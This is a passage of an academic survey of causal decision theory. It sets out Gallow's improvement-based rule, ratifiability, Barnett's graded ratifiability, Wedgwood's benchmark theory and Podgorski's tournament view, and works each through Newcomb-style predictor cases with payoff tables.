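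Gallow does not endorse Hare and Hedden's arguments, but he has another objection to decision dependence. In his example, your fairy godmother has left you a cake, worth 10, in whichever of Aleppo and Damascus she expected you to visit. If you go to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that the cake is there. If you go to Aleppo, there is a 60% chance that it is there. Where a is your credence that you will go to Aleppo, U(Aleppo) is 1 + 5a and U(Damascus) is 9 − 5a, so the orthodox rule requires you to go to Aleppo if a is above 0.8. But you could form an intention to go to Damascus, which would give you good evidence that you were going there, and the rule would then require you to go to Damascus. Gallow thinks that if you may take one step now, and may take a second once you have taken the first, then you may now take the first and go on to take the second. If you may form the intention, the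 orthodox rule breaks this principle, because it permits each step when you come to it but initially forbids going to Damascus.

A causalist can deny that you may form the intention to go to Damascus, because forming it is a way of choosing Damascus, and she already counts that choice as a mistake. Once you have the intention, your evidence supports believing that you will carry it out, but this does not make the intention rational. Her reply is consistent, but she must then criticise a traveller for choosing the city with the better record of cake, only because the traveller had expected to go to the other one.

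Some causalists willingly accept decision dependence, and Fusco (2023) relies on it to defend causal theory against a formal argument by Adam Elga. Podgorski points out that similar patterns arise outside decision theory. Suppose you ought to do what is best for your own children, and you have to decide which of two children to adopt. The standard for judging your choice then depends on which child you adopt. This comparison makes decision dependence look less like a defect peculiar to causal theory, but it doesn't help a causalist choose between the cities.

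### Requiring an act to be ratifiable

One way to remove act credences is to permit an act if and only if it is ratifiable. An act A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as high as U_A(B) for every available act B. Jeffrey introduced a requirement of this kind in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, and Harper defended one for causal decision theory in 1986. You can apply this test without saying how likely you are to do A.

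In Newcomb's problem, More passes this test and Less fails it. In Death in Damascus both cities fail, so the test forbids both options. Both cities pass in the story of the cake, because someone sure of choosing Damascus values Damascus at 9 and Aleppo at 1, while someone sure of choosing Aleppo values Aleppo at 6 and Damascus at 4. The test therefore allows either city, as it allows either F or G in Fortunate Prediction.

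Podgorski considers some repairs. One is to also require that an act have the highest causal utility by your present credences, but this makes the theory depend again on your credences about your own acts. Another is to permit every act whenever none is ratifiable. This ensures that some act is always permitted, but the theory then permits any act in cases such as Murder Lesion.

A ratifiable act can also be a poor one. Gallow gives an example from Skyrms with three shells and an infallible predictor.

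| | Prediction: F | Prediction: G | Prediction: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Choose G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Choose H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only F is ratifiable, because someone sure they will choose G would prefer H, and vice versa. Under this test, you should therefore choose F and get $1, although everyone who chooses G or H gets $9. Gallow thinks you should choose G or H.

If H is unavailable, G passes the ratifiability test, because someone sure of choosing G expects $9 from it and $1 from F. If H is available, both G and H fail. Adding an impermissible option has therefore made G impermissible too. So ratifiability has menu effects, even though it doesn't depend on your credences about which act you will choose.

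### Counting only the improvement

Gallow's own theory also takes account of how much better one act is than another. He distinguishes the news a choice can give you about how good your situation already was from the news it can give you about how much your act improves on the alternative. Evidentialists use both kinds of news and orthodox causalists use neither, but Gallow thinks you should use only the second.

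If X and Y are your only options, he compares

U_X(X) − U_X(Y) with U_Y(Y) − U_Y(X).

The first quantity is X's lead over Y for someone sure she will do X, and the second is Y's lead over X for someone sure she will do Y. An agent should choose the act with the larger lead, or the smaller deficit if both are negative.

| Options | Lead of the first, if sure of it | Lead of the second, if sure of it | Gallow's choice | Evidential choice |
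|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less, More | −10 | 10 | More | Less |
| F, G | 28 | 38 | G | G |
| Stay in Hoboken, take the free bus | 10 | 15 | Bus | Bus |
| Shoot, refrain | −5 | −7.5 | Shoot | Refrain |
| Press the button, do not press | −89 | −10 | Do not press | Do not press |

In Fortunate Prediction, you should take G whether or not F* is available, because F and F* tie with each other and G beats each of them by 38 to 28.

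Murder Lesion is a harder case for Gallow. With Joyce's payoffs, shooting has the smaller deficit, so Gallow's rule favours it, although Egan considers shooting irrational. If being tortured were worth −13 instead of −10, the rule would favour refraining. It also gives Egan's verdict on the button with Arntzenius's payoffs. So the rule can explain why you should refrain when a mistake would be bad enough, but it does not support the simple principle that you should never do what you expect to make things worse.

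Podgorski, who uses the same comparison, gives an example of a self-reinforcing decision in which it disagrees with evidential theory. If a predictor expected you to take box A, she put $10,000 in it. If she expected you to take box B, she put $1,000 in B and paid $1 million into your bank account yesterday. Evidentialists take B because people who do so are usually millionaires. On Gallow's rule you should take A, because your choice can't affect whether the million was paid, and people who take A usually gain $10,000 by doing so, while people who take B usually gain only $1,000. Robert Bassett, who discusses a similar case, thinks either choice is rational.

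### Is an even split a prediction?

Rearranging Gallow's comparison shows how close it is to the orthodox rule. X has the larger lead exactly when

U_X(X) + U_Y(X) is greater than U_X(Y) + U_Y(Y).

Dividing both sides by 2 gives the causal utilities of X and Y for someone with a credence of one half in each act. So when there are two options, Gallow gives everyone the advice that an orthodox causalist gives someone evenly split between them. In Murder Lesion, for example, shooting has a causal utility of 1.25 when your credence that you will shoot is one half.

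A critic might say that this replaces your prediction of yourself with an arbitrary one. Podgorski's explanation is that, while you are deciding, neither act's perspective should count for more than the other's. On this view the halves are not estimates of what you will do, so evidence about your habits cannot correct them. An orthodox causalist will still object that you can use such evidence to work out where the money is. Suppose records show that 90% of people like you choose G, and you are about to take F. The causalist thinks the records give you a good reason to expect money in G, but they make no difference under Gallow's rule.

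The halves also explain why the seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game can still make money. With the same 75% accuracy and evenly spread errors, a person sure of buying box 1 thinks that buying it is $0.25 worse than declining. But a person sure of declining gives box 1 an 87.5% chance of containing $3, so she values buying it at $1.625. Declining has the larger deficit, so Gallow's rule favours buying. The two boxes tie, so the rule permits buying either but not declining, and a causalist who wants to decline has to do more than give up act credences.

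Gallow's rule does better in the game with the $40 envelope. In his version, the predictor is 80% reliable and puts $40 in each box if she expects you to take the envelope. Someone sure of taking box A would expect $26 more from the envelope, while someone sure of taking the envelope would expect only $2 more from box A. The same is true of box B, so by his rule you should take the envelope, as Spencer and Wells recommend.

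### When the pairwise winners form a circle

Barnett agrees with Gallow about which act to prefer when there are only two. He handles larger menus using only these pairwise comparisons, so on his view you should prefer X to Y whenever you would prefer X if they were your only options. This view, called graded ratifiability, doesn't use your credences about which act you will choose, and a third option can never change a preference between the other two.

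The trouble is that the preferences can form a cycle. One of Gallow's examples has three boxes, P, Q and R. The predictor put $50 in R if she expected you to choose P, $150 in P if she expected Q, and $100 in Q if she expected R. Her predictions are 80% reliable, with a 10% chance of each of the two possible errors.

| | Sure you will take P | Sure you will take Q | Sure you will take R |
|---|---|---|---|
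| Causal utility of P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Causal utility of Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Causal utility of R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Someone sure of choosing P values P 5 more than Q, and someone sure of choosing Q values Q 110 less than P. P therefore beats Q by 5 − (−110) = 115. In the same way, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. Barnett recognises that his theory leads to cyclic preferences in such cases, and according to Podgorski he does not try to turn it into a theory of what you ought to do. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational. If you prefer P to Q and Q to R, you should prefer P to R, not R to P.

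Gallow treats each pairwise result as a reason whose strength is the margin of victory. You list the reasons from strongest to weakest and go down the list, crossing out any that would complete a circle with those you have kept. Here you cross out the preference for R over P, because its margin is only 15, and you are left with P above Q above R. If several reasons are equally strong, you consider the different ways of ordering them, subject to some restrictions, and may choose any option that ranks first under at least one of them. In Utility Cycle each box beats another by 140, so you may take any of the three. The procedure comes from a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman, with options in place of candidates.

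Gallow proves that, on this theory, adding a duplicate never affects whether you may choose the other options. But the theory still has menu effects. If Q is closed but there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly predicted Q, you should take R instead of P. If Q is open, you should take P, and you may not take Q. An evidentialist values P at 15 and R at 5, so she prefers P to R on both menus. Gallow can say that Q is relevant because adding it creates a new cycle, but this is a reason to tolerate the menu effect and doesn't remove it.

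His theory also sometimes recommends an act that another act dominates. In an example from Spencer and Wells, you point at a black box or a white box and receive its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she did not expect you to point at. She is always right if you point with your left hand, but right only half the time if you use your right hand, which costs you $1. Pointing at a given box with your left hand gets you $1 more than pointing at it with your right, whichever prediction she made. Yet people who use their right hand get $49 on average, while those who use their left get nothing.

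On Gallow's comparison, pointing at a box with the left hand beats pointing at the same box with the right hand, but only by 2. Pointing at one box with the right hand beats pointing at the other box with the left hand by 98. The larger margins take priority, so you should use your right hand. Like Spencer and Wells, Gallow accepts this result. He compares it to a case in which God offers you any finite number of days in heaven. Every number is worse than some larger one, but it does not follow that every choice is impermissible.

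The comparison is inexact because every option in heaven is dominated by another, while nothing dominates pointing with your left hand. Gallow has to treat the thought "the other box would have been better" as the same kind of objection to an act as dominance. This fits his theory, but it means he can no longer use the simplest argument for taking More, which is that you should never choose a dominated act.

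### Benchmarks

Wedgwood compares each act with a benchmark instead of with one rival at a time. As Podgorski presents the theory, the benchmark for an act X is the average causal utility of all the options, as calculated by someone sure they will choose X. On this theory, you should choose the act that exceeds its benchmark by the most or, if none does, the one that falls short by the least.

With two options, an act's score is half its lead over the other, so Wedgwood and Gallow agree. In Fortunate Prediction, F scores 14 and G scores 19. With more options, they can disagree. Suppose we add a duplicate of G. Someone sure of F values the three boxes at 40, 12 and 12, so F is about 18.7 above the average. Someone sure of G values them at 10, 48 and 48, so G is only about 12.7 above the average. The theory now recommends F, because the second copy of G has raised the benchmark for G. This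 theory uses no act credences, yet adding a worthless duplicate changes its recommendation. Setting the benchmark at the value of the best option would prevent this, but F and G would then always tie at 0. Podgorski doubts that there is any principled way to choose the benchmark.

His main objection involves three cities and an almost infallible Death. You live in Aleppo and would rather die there than anywhere else. If you go to Babylon, you are certain to die.

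| | Death expected Aleppo | Death expected Damascus | Death expected Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Staying in Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark, and going to Damascus about 366 short. Going to Babylon exactly meets its benchmark, because someone sure of going there expects the same bad result in every city. Benchmark theory therefore recommends going to Babylon, although Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually far worse.

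Wedgwood replies that you should exclude options that do not deserve to be taken seriously, including dominated ones, before you calculate benchmarks. But Podgorski reports R. A. Briggs's objection that a slight change to the case avoids this restriction. If dying in Babylon when Death expected you there is better by a tiny fraction of a point, Babylon is no longer dominated and wins easily. An improvement that small should not turn an absurd option into the only rational one.

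### Tournaments

Podgorski returns to pairwise comparisons and treats them as a tournament, in which each option is matched against every other and Gallow's comparison determines the winner. In the version Podgorski uses for illustration, you may choose any member of the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, it is the only permissible choice. Aleppo beats both Damascus and Babylon, so you should stay at home.

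This version has a useful guarantee that Gallow's theory lacks: adding an option you may not choose never affects which other options you may choose. In the example with boxes P, Q and R, you must take R when Q is closed. When Q is open, each box beats one of the others and loses to the other, and you may take any of them. Opening Q therefore makes P permissible, but this doesn't break the guarantee because Q is permissible too. Podgorski accepts this menu effect as mild.

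Hare and Hedden's crates show a drawback of the guarantee. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1,000. A tournament ignores these margins once it has decided the matches, so it permits all three crates, including A, which never pays more than B, and C, which pays nothing to anyone who chooses it. Gallow's method keeps A's large victory over C and drops one of the two narrow ones, so you may choose A or B but not C. Both theories permit A, which would be impermissible if A and B were the only crates. Podgorski thinks the case is puzzling enough that a shrug is a reasonable answer. But the difference between margins of 1 and 1,000 seems relevant, and it is odd to use the size of leads to decide each match and then ignore the size of the victories.

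### Why menu effects keep returning

Podgorski proves a result that explains why none of these repairs matches evidential theory. Suppose a theory gives every option an overall score, using only values of the form U_B(A). Suppose also that its comparison of X with Y depends only on how the two look to someone sure of X and to someone sure of Y, so no third option can affect it. Then the comparison can depend only on U_X(X) and U_Y(Y). These are the evidential values of X and Y, so any sensible theory of this kind agrees with evidential theory.

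Adding a third option, $90 in cash, to Less and More shows why. Suppose someone who is sure they will take the cash assigns a value of 90 to Less and 20 to More.

| | Sure you will take Less | Sure you will take More | Sure you will take the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal utility of Less | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Causal utility of More | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Causal utility of the cash | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When you compare Less with the cash, all four relevant numbers are 90, so the two options must have the same score. When you compare the cash with More, the numbers are 90 for the cash and 20 for More from both relevant perspectives, so the cash must have the higher score. Less therefore scores higher than More. But the four numbers relevant to comparing Less with More are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the theory must recommend Less there too.

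Each of the causal theories rejects something in this argument. The orthodox rule uses act credences as well as the numbers in the table. Barnett's theory doesn't give options an overall score, so it allows you to prefer the cash to More and More to Less while being indifferent between Less and the cash. Gallow's method also ranks the cash above More and More above Less, but the availability of More breaks the tie between Less and the cash. On his method, you may take either Less or the cash if More is unavailable, but you must take the cash if More is available.
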